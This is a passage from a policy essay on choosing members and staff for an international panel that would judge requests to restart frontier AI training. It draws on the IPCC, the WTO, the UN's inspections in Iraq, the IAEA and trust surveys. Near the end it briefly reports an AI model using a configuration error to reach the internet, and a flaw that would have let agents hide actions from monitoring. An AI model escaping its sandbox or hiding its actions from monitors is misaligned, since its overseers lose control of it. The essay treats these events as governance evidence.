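Having more authors from the Global South did not bring them equal influence. An IPCC task group on gender surveyed 1,520 contributors and published its findings in 2019. Only 65% of respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Some said that colleagues had dismissed them or others for weak English or for coming from a developing country. Another of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees said that men from the Global South who weren't native English speakers were also silenced. When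 the interviewee raised this with the loudest colleagues, they blamed the deadline. A restart panel with a company waiting for its answer would face similar time pressure.

Several contributors to the IPCC's sixth assessment have described the problem. The Intercept (2022) reported that Yamina Saheb, a lead author with French and Algerian citizenship, was stunned by how the IPCC treated researchers from the Global South. Caretta and Maharaj (2024) argue from their own experience that, in the words of their title, *Diversity in IPCC author’s composition does not equate to inclusion*. In *Adverse Climate*, other IPCC authors warn that reforms could become tokenistic unless the IPCC deals with unequal power.

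Only 533 people, about a third, answered the survey, and just 9% of them were from Africa. Authors who felt ignored may also have been more willing to speak. None of these accounts compares drafts to see whose text was kept. But the IPCC's chair has a similar concern. In African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024), he said that nearly two-thirds of the IPCC's 34-member Bureau came from developing countries, and that one of the priorities was now the quality of participation in meetings.

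### Paired co-chairs

The UN General Assembly requires its AI panel to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 the members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian and the world's most cited computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The pairing suits a panel that also studies AI's effects on society. On a restart panel, a similar pair might leave one co-chair to handle the evidence and the other to provide geographic balance, so both would need to be able to assess a safety case.

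The IPCC pairs the co-chairs of its working groups in the same way, and these co-chairs have considerable influence. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the physical science group for the sixth assessment, told Tandon that she had selected 234 authors from about 1,000 nominees. Yet that group had the lowest share of Global South authors, so pairing the chairs did not produce equal authorship.

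The Montreal Protocol's technical panel, TEAP, aims for about half its members to come from "Article 5" countries, the developing countries that the treaty gives more time to comply. Under UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, each TEAP committee should have two co-chairs, chosen with geography, gender and expertise in mind. According to TEAP's *2026 Progress Report*, ten of the panel's 21 members came from Article 5 countries, and four of the five committees had co-chairs from both Article 5 and other countries. The fire suppression committee had one British and one American co-chair and was looking for one from an Article 5 country.

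The rule for a restart panel could follow TEAP's handling of that vacancy. TEAP puts expertise first, so the committee kept working with the chairs it had while it searched. TEAP also publishes a yearly table of the expertise it lacks, so governments know what kind of person to nominate. The restart panel's rule could add a deadline for filling the post, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent.

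Co-chairs can also change how a meeting runs. Masson-Delmotte noticed that people from the United States and Europe were used to speaking up, while members from some Asian cultures thought it rude to speak before the chair invited them. At almost no cost, Restart co-chairs could collect every member's written view before the discussion and ask the least senior members to speak first.

### What keeps people out, and what it would cost to fix

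In the IPCC survey, 55% of respondents named lack of time as a barrier, 31% named trouble getting computers or research materials, and 31% named poor financial support from their home country. IPCC authors work without pay, often on top of a full-time job. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired the working group on impacts, saw authors with the fewest resources drop out when the workload grew.

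The UN's AI panel does little to remove these barriers. The resolution does not mention pay for members, and it leaves travel support to voluntary contributions from states and private donors. It asks the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat within existing resources. A restart panel that relied on donations would have to find money that didn't come from the companies.

Some remedies create new problems. The IPCC funds travel only for people from developing countries. TEAP reports that many of its experts from richer countries now lack travel money because the governments that nominated them don't always pay. It wants funding that does not depend on where a member comes from. Online meetings are cheaper, but TEAP finds it hard to build the trust needed for consensus without meeting in person, especially with new members. PreventionWeb also mentions unreliable internet as an obstacle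 for people in developing countries.

Visas could be a bigger obstacle for a body in the United States. In 2025 the US government refused visas to Palestinian officials who planned to attend the UN General Assembly, despite its agreement to admit delegates. The halt agreement should oblige the host country to admit panel members and staff, and the body should have a second office in another country in case the host refuses.

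Language affects members' ability to speak in meetings and read documents. The IPCC's meetings are in English, and so are TEAP's meetings and reports. Interpreters could help a restart panel, but members would also need translations of the companies' records, and a poor translation could obscure an important detail.

The next table estimates what the remedies would cost for ten panel members from developing countries. It assumes the members live at home and travel to twelve reviews a year, each with five days of meetings. All prices except the cost of the chips are assumptions.

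| Barrier | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid time | Full-time pay of $250,000 each | $2.5 million a year |
| Travel | Twelve trips each, at $6,000 a trip | $720,000 a year |
| Computing access | Sixteen H100 chips for members' own checks | $500,000 once |
| Visas | One legal officer, plus the host country's promise | $250,000 a year |
| Language | Two interpreters for each of three languages, at $1,000 a day | $360,000 a year |
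| Loss of trained people | Ten research posts at home for former members and staff, at $100,000 each | $1 million a year |

The yearly costs total about $4.8 million, less than 6% of AISI's budget. More than half of that is pay, which the body would owe to members from any country. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave these barriers in place. The host country's promise on visas may be harder to get than the money.

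### How long it takes to train people

The quickest way to find qualified Global South members is to recruit those who already work abroad, which would take months. Everyone else would need training, which would take longer for people with less relevant experience.

| Route | Whom it suits | Time until they could help judge a request | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting nationals who work abroad | Any role, including the few people with frontier experience | Under a year | Normal pay |
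| Paid post on the technical staff | Machine-learning researchers and security engineers | One to two years | $250,000 per person per year |
| A year at an AI safety institute, then a year as a tester at the body | Recent PhDs | Two years | $400,000 per person |
| Regional test centre | Local teams of about 20 | Four to five years | $17.6 million a year per centre |

The times are estimated from AISI's first three years. A new centre in Africa or Latin America would at first lack both a rich government's backing and recruits from Google DeepMind, so the estimated times are a year or two longer. The cost assumes that each centre would spend as much per technical employee as AISI does. Three centres would cost about $53 million a year, much more than all the remedies in the previous table.

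The existing institutes in India and Singapore could become regional centres sooner. Their staff could use a secure connection to the body's own computers instead of holding copies of a company's model or code. Each extra copy would give thieves another target, and the companies and their governments would probably refuse to allow it.

The IPCC has something like a placement scheme. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Global Climate Excellence*, 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition have joined the seventh assessment as chapter scientists, who mainly give technical and coordination support. The equivalent on a restart body would be a junior tester who prepared evidence for a panel member, learned how the panel reasoned, and later applied for a seat.

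Working on an assessment can help build a career. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees said that IPCC authors join international networks, which help them publish in leading journals. But the same networks can lead to jobs abroad. If half the people trained for a 20-person regional centre left, the body would have to train 40. At an assumed $150,000 per one-year placement, the training would cost $6 million instead of $3 million. The centres would lose fewer people if they paid international salaries, but they might then draw staff away from local universities.

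None of these routes would give anyone experience of frontier training once a halt had begun. Before a halt, states could ask the companies to reserve a third of their outside evaluator places for scientists from developing countries that have no frontier developer. If there were 30 places, those ten scientists might become the only people still living in such countries who had watched a full-scale training run.

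## Who appoints the panel and who can block it

National caps and reserved seats determine how many members come from each group of countries, but someone still has to choose the individuals. The appointer may be able to predict how the panel will vote, and anyone who can block appointments may be able to leave it with too few members to meet.

### Nomination by states

The simplest method is for governments to name the members. A government that chose a member has less excuse to reject the panel's decisions. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations over the UN's AI panel. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments more involved in nominating experts, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General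 chose the candidates and gave "due consideration" to states' nominees.

Governments may nominate people for their loyalty, and some can't tell who is qualified. The UN panel's first report found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Officials without that expertise would also struggle to judge which scientists have it.

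The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq show how government involvement can both help and harm an expert body. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it experts who knew from the inside how weapons programmes worked, and usually went on paying them. In 1995, after UNSCOM's experts pressed Iraq to explain its large imports of material for growing bacteria, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

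In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and other governments now had reason to believe it. UNSCOM had left Iraq the month before, just ahead of American and British air strikes, and never went back.

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. The UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government, and the inspectors' salaries came from Iraq's oil revenues. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them information in return.

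The inspectorate lost some experience in the change, because many UNSCOM veterans did not move to the new commission. UNMOVIC had almost three years to train replacements, because Iraq did not admit it until November 2002. It then made more than 700 inspections in under four months and found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range. It reported no stockpiles of banned weapons, and American searchers found none after the invasion. That record suggests UNMOVIC was competent, but UNSCOM had the harder job, because it was looking for programmes that Iraq was hiding.

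UNMOVIC employed and paid its own staff, so governments that had suspected UNSCOM of working for Washington had less reason to suspect it. A restart body should also employ and pay its own technical staff, even those whom governments suggest. This would protect the staff from the charge of spying, but it wouldn't make a government accept an unwelcome finding. The United States went to war in March 2003 without waiting for UNMOVIC's inspectors to finish.

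Great powers also influenced who led the inspectors. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan first proposed Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head. Russia, China and France objected, and the Security Council then accepted Blix.

### A slate confirmed by vote

For the UN's AI panel, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. An earlier draft, circulated in June (United Nations, 2025), had called for a "closed list". The final resolution dropped the word "closed", but the Assembly still voted on all 40 names together.

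Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the applications, including the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to let this office run the panel's secretariat, partly because UN agencies compete for work on AI. The governments had still left the Secretary-General free to involve the office in choosing the members.

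Guterres presented his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Assembly approved it eight days later by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote.

According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the United States' delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The first objection would have applied whoever the members were. The second has some basis, because the resolution required published criteria but did not require the reviewers to explain why they preferred one candidate to another. The Group of 77 (2026) reminded the Assembly that developing countries had also asked for a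 transparent process based on merit, but these countries welcomed the result.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose him in the vote without withholding support from all 40 candidates. Mexico regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the list as a whole.

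Voting on a slate prevents governments from trading one name for another, but a problem with one member then affects the whole panel. Ahmed (2026) reported in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The resolution that created the panel has no procedure for removing a member. A restart body would need one, because a company could challenge a refusal by pointing to a single member's undisclosed tie.

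The United States could ignore the panel after losing the vote 117 to 2, because the panel only writes reports. A restart panel would decide whether American companies could train AI models. If other states could appoint it over American objections, the United States would probably not join the agreement, and China would have the same reason to stay out. Both would want the right to reject a slate of nominees.

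### What happens when one state can refuse

Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could block appointments to its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. Governments made these appointments by consensus, so a proposal passed only if no government at the meeting formally objected. The body had seven seats, and each appeal needed three of its members. Appellate Body members served four-year terms that the WTO could renew once.

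The United States used this power long before the body stopped working. Cox's history of American vetoes begins with Jennifer Hillman in 2011 and James Gathii in 2013. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disagreed with four decisions he had helped make. It said members should be "accountable for the views they have endorsed", according to *The Obama Administration's Attack on Appellate Body Independence Shows The Need* (2016). Two of the four decisions concerned successful Chinese challenges to American duties.

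The Trump administration went further and blocked the selection of any new members. In 2018 it also refused Shree Baboo Servansing a second term, but said this was no reflection on him. It complained that the Appellate Body had gone beyond WTO rules, missed its 90-day deadline and let members finish cases after their terms expired. *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019) explains that this last practice rested on a rule the Appellate Body had written for itself. The United States argued that governments had never agreed to that rule. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the body could no longer hear appeals.

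Seven years later, the WTO's Appellate Body still can't hear appeals. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused, and the proposal failed for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. Governments have done this 25 times, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

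Hillman suggested that governments get around the problem by using arbitration, and 61 WTO members have since joined an arrangement to do so. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that the arrangement has resolved two appeals, and argues that its real success is members' promise not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body. The United States has not joined. *Breaking the impasse of appointing members of the WTO Appellate Body* proposes that the WTO's General Council appoint fewer than seven members, which would raise the question of whether a majority may overrule an objector. If the United States or China blocked a restart panel, the other states could set up a replacement through a similar arrangement, but it would have no power over most of the companies that wanted to train models.

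If the restart panel had no members, the agreement would determine whether the halt continued or lapsed, and either rule would give some government a reason to block appointments. If the halt continued, a government that never wanted a restart could prevent one by refusing every candidate. If it lapsed, a government that wanted to resume rapid development could end the halt the same way.

States could reduce the reward for blocking appointments with three provisions. First, members would stay in their seats until their successors arrived. The treaty would have to say so, because the United States objected to the WTO's version partly because it was not in the treaty. Second, each member would serve a single term, so no government could punish a member's vote by refusing to reappoint them, as the United States did with Chang. Third, if a seat remained empty for 90 days, an official whom all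 the states had accepted in advance would fill it from an approved list.

### Choice by scientific academies

National academies of science, rather than governments, could choose the members. Academies know how to assess a scientist's record, and their candidates might look less like diplomats.

National academies vary in their independence. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private body that elects its own members, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, so asking it for names would in practice mean asking the Chinese government. Academies also tend to reward achievement over a whole career, and few of their members have recently trained a large model. Members can also have company ties. Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

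Academies would be better at checking candidates than at choosing them. They could confirm that a statistician or a biosecurity specialist met the entry standard for a seat, but to assess scientists who train AI models, they would have to ask people who had done that work.

### A seat for each side and a neutral chair

In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chair. Iran and the United States have used the same idea despite their hostility. Their tribunal in The Hague, which has settled claims between them since 1981, has three members from each country and three neutral ones. In 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a neutral judge, but the tribunal went on to decide thousands of claims.

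Arbitrators seem to favour the side that chose them. Albert Jan van den Berg, himself an arbitrator, found that almost all the dissenting opinions he examined in disputes between investors and states came from the arbitrator the losing side had appointed. This doesn't prove that the appointment changed anyone's mind, since each side looks for an arbitrator who already shares its views.

In an experiment published in 2017, Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev tested whether arbitrators favour the side that appoints them even when it has not selected them for their opinions. They gave arbitration professionals an imaginary case and varied which side had supposedly appointed them. The participants tended to favour that side. They had no fee or future appointment at stake, so the effect could be larger in real disputes. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo studied real votes at the International Court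 of Justice and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them.

On a 15-seat restart panel, the United States and China might each choose five members and agree on five neutral ones. If the two governments' choices voted as opposing blocs, any three neutral members would decide the result. The neutral members would probably have the least frontier experience, because by the earlier estimate only about three of the 11 available training scientists would be neither American nor Chinese. They would have to rely on explanations from colleagues chosen by the two governments.

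This method suits disputes with two sides, but a restart request has more than two. Pairing could still work for a smaller job, such as two inspectors reporting jointly on one data centre.

### Striking names from a list

Each side can remove the candidates it trusts least instead of choosing its own members. Under the arbitration rules of the UN's trade law commission, a neutral official can send both sides the same list. Each side deletes the names it objects to and ranks the rest, and the official appoints from the names neither side deleted. If too few are left, the official can choose without the list.

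Striking candidates avoids the bias that Puig and Strezhnev found, because no member owes a seat to one side. But it also tends to remove people with strong reputations. A scientist who had publicly criticised both American and Chinese companies might be an excellent panel member and also the first candidate struck.

Nuclear inspection shows what can happen without a limit on objections. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency needs a state's consent for each inspector, and the state may object to one at any time, after which the agency has to propose someone else. Only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the agency's board. In 2007 Iran banned 38 inspectors, apparently in retaliation for UN sanctions. In 2010 it objected to two more, saying their reports had been wrong. Its ambassador pointed out that every state had this right and that Iran had accepted more than 150 other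 inspectors, according to Kyodo News' *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010).

The remaining inspectors' expertise mattered more than their number. By 2010 Iran was also refusing inspectors from the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. The Associated Press (2010) reported that experts from these countries have knowledge of weapons research that agency officials say the International Atomic Energy Agency can't provide through training.

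In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several more inspectors. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, wrote that Iran had in effect removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors, who had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. He condemned the step but acknowledged that the agreement permitted it. The board took no action at its November meeting, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, but in June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals (IAEA, 2025). The agency has had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, a much larger problem with a different cause.

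The restart body's technical staff would be just as vulnerable to vetoes. If a government could refuse a third of the 11 training scientists in the middle estimate, about seven would be left. Governments and companies should have to give a reason for objecting to a staff member, such as an undisclosed tie, and someone else should decide whether the reason is good enough. For panel seats, where trust matters more, it may be reasonable to allow a few rejections without reasons in order to get their consent.

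### Sixty names for fifteen seats

Suppose the panel has 15 seats and the body has a roster of 60 people who have passed its competence and conflict-of-interest checks. Twelve of the 60 have frontier experience. The illustrative panel of 25 had seven such members, so at the same proportion a panel of 15 needs about four.

The United States, China and a third side made up of the other states take turns striking names, with the same number of strikes each. With 15 strikes per side, exactly 15 people would remain, and all would get seats. The number with frontier experience would depend on whom the sides struck.

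If the three sides struck people without regard to experience, about 20% of the strikes would fall on the 12, who make up 20% of the roster. But the sides might target the 12 out of distrust of their former employers. The table shows how many of the 12 would be left if 20%, half or all of the strikes fell on them.

| Strikes per side | Names left on the roster | Frontier experience left, if 20% of strikes hit it | If half do | If all do |
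|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 48 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 42 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 36 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the sides used every strike on people who had worked on a frontier model, four strikes each would remove all of them from the roster. The 48 names left would still be enough to fill all 15 seats three times over. If only half the strikes were used on people with frontier experience, three of them would be left after six strikes each, one fewer than the panel needs, and none would be left after eight.

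Two hostile states could block the panel on their own. Suppose five of the 12 candidates had worked at American companies, five at Chinese companies and two elsewhere, and no other state struck anyone. If the United States struck four people from Chinese companies and China struck four from American ones, the four people needed would remain. If each struck a fifth, only two would remain and the panel could not be filled.

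Adding more people with frontier experience to the roster helps less as each side gets more strikes. The roster would need 19 of them to be sure of keeping four after five strikes per side, and 34 after ten. The middle estimate is that only 44 such people would be willing to join the body in any role. Training scientists are scarcer. If all 11 went on the roster, the technical staff would have none, and three strikes per side could leave only two on the roster.

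A separate limit on strikes against scarce specialists would keep more of them in the pool. If each of the three sides could strike only one person with frontier experience and five others, at least nine of the 12 people with frontier experience and 33 of the other 48 would remain. Washington could still remove the former DeepSeek scientist it trusted least, but it could not strike a second, who might then get a seat.

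### Drawing lots

A lottery to pick 15 people from the 42 who remain would prevent any government from choosing them. The WTO has used random selection in a more limited way. When its Appellate Body still worked, chance helped determine which three members heard a case, so that governments could not predict who would judge them.

Choosing the panel by lottery prevents lobbying over who is picked, but it can leave too few people with frontier experience. If the body drew 15 names from the original roster of 60, the panel would have three such people on average. It would have fewer than the four it needs about 66% of the time, and none about 2% of the time. The body can avoid this by holding two draws, one for four seats among people with frontier experience and one for the other 11.

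Two draws could not guarantee equal numbers of Americans and Chinese, seats for the Global South, or a specialist in each of the five questions that a panel must answer. Each of these requirements would need its own draw, and every added condition would make the groups smaller. If a group had only one member, that person would be certain to get the seat. With only a handful of training scientists on the roster, everyone would know in advance roughly who would take those seats.

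With a lottery, governments can't choose the winners, so they will also try to influence who may join the roster, perhaps by demanding an entry test that their rivals' experts would fail. The body should publish the test and the reasons for each rejection, which the UN did not have to do for its panel. The states could then approve the roster once, before any company had made a request, so that nobody would know whose training the panel would judge first. When a member resigned, the body would draw a replacement from the same part of the roster, so no government could keep the seat empty.

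## Testing complete staffing designs on one restart request

A roster, limited strikes and a lottery would settle how panelists are chosen. But there is a short argument that no panel could be both competent and trusted, and if it is correct, that effort would be wasted.

### The argument that no method can work

The argument has three premises:

- A panel can judge a restart request competently only if its members have recent frontier experience.
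- People get that experience by working for the companies, so they bring ties to the companies with them.
- Governments, companies and the public will not trust a panel whose members have such ties.

If all three are true, every panel is either incompetent or distrusted, and better selection rules only exchange one failure for the other.

The argument depends on how many experienced members a competent panel needs and how many tied members would destroy trust, but it includes neither number. If a few experienced members make a panel competent, the conclusion follows only if a few tied members out of 25 are enough to destroy trust. If trust survives until tied members hold a majority, the conclusion follows only if competence takes at least 13 experienced voters. Each premise is plausible on one of these readings, but the conclusion follows only if all the premises are true on the same reading.

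A simple calculation suggests that a few members with frontier experience are enough for competence. Suppose the company's forecast contains one serious flaw and members read the file independently. Each member with frontier experience has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw, and each other member has a 1% chance.

| Members with frontier experience, out of 25 | Chance that at least one member notices |
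|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 7 | 93% |
| 14 | 99% |

The percentages for individual members are guesses, but the gains would shrink in much the same way with other guesses. Going from none to seven adds 71 points, and going from seven to 14 adds six. The second gain is even smaller if people who trained at the same few companies share blind spots. If, in one case out of five, none of them could see the flaw, the overall chance of spotting it would be about 78% with seven and 82% with 14.

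The premise about ties is true of experts' pasts, since almost everyone who has trained a frontier model did so as a company employee. It is less true of their present, because a scientist can leave her job, sell her shares and end her contracts, though she will keep her old friends and habits of thought.

The premise about trust is the weakest because it is a prediction about how several very different groups would react, and the available evidence supports only a mild version of it.

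### Whose trust matters

The states with frontier developers matter most, because the halt would collapse if the United States or China left. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed people in both countries and found that each public trusted its own government most on AI and the rival government least, with research institutes and technology firms in between.

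The American and Chinese governments both objected when Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for the industry to pace AI development. Donald Trump rejected new guardrails, arguing that they would help China. Chinese officials described the proposal as an American attempt to contain their country, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026).

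Other states have less power over the halt, but their citizens seem more open to an international body. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to compare pairs of invented AI rules and pick the one they preferred. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international rules over national ones. Chinese respondents favoured national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was small, about a quarter of the 12-point preference for safety over innovation.

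In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. A panel full of Americans and Chinese would start at a disadvantage in many of these countries.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the companies on what would make them accept a refusal. They would probably care most about whether the panel understood their systems, kept their secrets and decided quickly. A company that lost confidence in the panel could lobby its government to leave the agreement, or answer the staff's questions as slowly as the rules allowed.

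The public would not take part in any decision, but voters can punish a government for joining a halt or for abandoning one. Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, in *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, compared leaders' and citizens' views of six international organisations, using surveys from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and found a notable gap. A panel that satisfied ministers might therefore not satisfy voters.

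### What earns trust

Most people polled in the United States and Britain want someone outside the AI companies to check them. In a poll released on 30 September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders (El Balad, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*). Britons are also wary of their government. In polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, but 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies first (TechRound, *public dont trust tech companies reports find*).

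People are less sure who should do the checking. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Many Americans therefore accept some company involvement, although running an AI system is a different job from deciding whether a company may train one.

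Experiments can isolate the effect of company ties. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, told American adults about a planned food safety study and varied which of four possible partners would carry it out: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the nonprofit Union of Concerned Scientists. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how fair the research would be.

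Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment, which had 526 participants, and by 0.73 in the second, which had 627. Adding the nonprofit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, not enough to offset the effect of including Kellogg's. Adding the university made no clear difference.

That only partly supports the premise about trust. In the first experiment, a study run by all four partners scored 4.56, compared with 3.64 for Kellogg's alone and 5.29 for the other three without it. People trusted the mixed group less than the independent one, but still rated it above the middle of the scale. Besley and colleagues deliberately chose a food company that people liked, and an AI company might reduce trust more.

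Professionals may react less to disclosures of industry funding. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised trial in which 393 Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a clinical trial. For about half of them, the summary disclosed industry funding. Their average credibility ratings were 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The clinical trial's outcome had a larger effect, with average ratings of 5.10 when it was negative and 4.29 when it was positive. People might likewise believe a restart panel's refusal more readily than its approval, whoever sat on it.

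Company ties are also only one influence on trust. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a 2016 experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read one favourable sentence about an international organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything.

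| What the sentence described | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | 0.38 |
| Solving problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Equal say for countries | 0.26 |

All six qualities raised confidence, so a panel can earn trust through both how it works and what it achieves. Equal say, the quality closest to giving every region seats, helped least. For security, though, only open decisions and effects on democracy made a clear difference, and for climate change none of the six did. Dellmuth and colleagues didn't test whether people want experts to make the decisions, which is the quality that matters most here.

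All this evidence comes from citizens and doctors. A government deciding whether to let a rival's company train has far more at stake and can consult its own intelligence agencies. The dismissal of Collin Burns suggests that one past employer can be enough to end a government's trust. The argument that no method can work requires the premise to hold for every audience. It doesn't, though it may hold for some governments at some moments.

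### A request to finish a stopped run

No panel was involved when the US Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide in June 2026, or when it reversed the order 18 days later. Tucker and colleagues object that both steps rested on officials' discretion rather than on a process set out in law.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It published its account three weeks later.

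OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A panel would have asked about routes that took some effort to exploit. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

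We compare the four panels on an invented restart request. Company C, an American developer, had completed 60% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations when the halt began, and it asks to finish it. It submits tests in which the partly trained model never broke into a well-defended network, and a forecast that the finished model won't either. It also reports that it has closed every escape route its own agents found.

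The file's one serious flaw is that its forecast extends the trend from the first 60% of the run, although the last 40% adds a new stage of reinforcement learning. Only one line in an appendix mentions this stage. To test whether each panel can also recognise a good request, suppose it receives a second file, identical except that the forecast properly covers the new stage and the run is safe.

### Four panels of 25

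The expert panel would have the best people in each role, regardless of their ties to AI companies. All four training scientists would come from the companies. Perhaps eight of the 12 testers, alignment researchers and security engineers would too, and perhaps two of the other nine members. In total, 14 members would have frontier experience. Perhaps four more would have company grants or consulting contracts, bringing the number with ties to 18.

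This panel would almost certainly notice the new stage. But its members, who had all launched runs on similar forecasts, might think it normal practice, and 18 votes would come from people with a reason to sympathise. Their ties would add about one vote for approval if they had as much influence as on the average American drug committee, and almost seven if they had as much as at the 2005 meeting on painkillers. The panel's most likely error is therefore to approve the flawed request.

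China would reject that approval, and many states without frontier developers would see the panel as an industry committee. If the panel refused instead, Company C would blame the members from its competitors. The best argument for this design is that a mistaken approval might be impossible to undo, so the decision should go to the people who know most. Panel members from rival companies would also have a strong incentive to look for flaws in Company C's file, but that protection would disappear in a vote on a general restart.

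The no-ties panel bars anyone who has ever worked for, or taken money from, a frontier developer, so it would have no members with frontier experience. By the earlier calculation, it would have a 22% chance of spotting the flaw. Cautious members who couldn't check the forecast would probably refuse both files, so this panel is the most likely to refuse a safe run.

Company C and the US government would reject such a refusal as ignorant, while China and the public would probably accept it. Supporters could reply that a company should not be training a model if it cannot explain to competent outsiders why the run is safe. This is a good reason to demand clear evidence, but a clear explanation can still be wrong, and Company C's trend line is dangerous partly because it is easy to understand.

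The representative panel prioritizes nationality and region and asks members only to disclose their ties, as the UN's AI panel does. If company ties were as common as on the UN panel, about six of the 25 members would have them, and about two might have frontier experience.

One of the two would have to notice the flaw and then persuade 12 others who could not check it. If neither did, members would probably follow the staff's summary or settle on approval with conditions unrelated to the new stage. The most likely error is again approving the flawed request, but through deference rather than sympathy.

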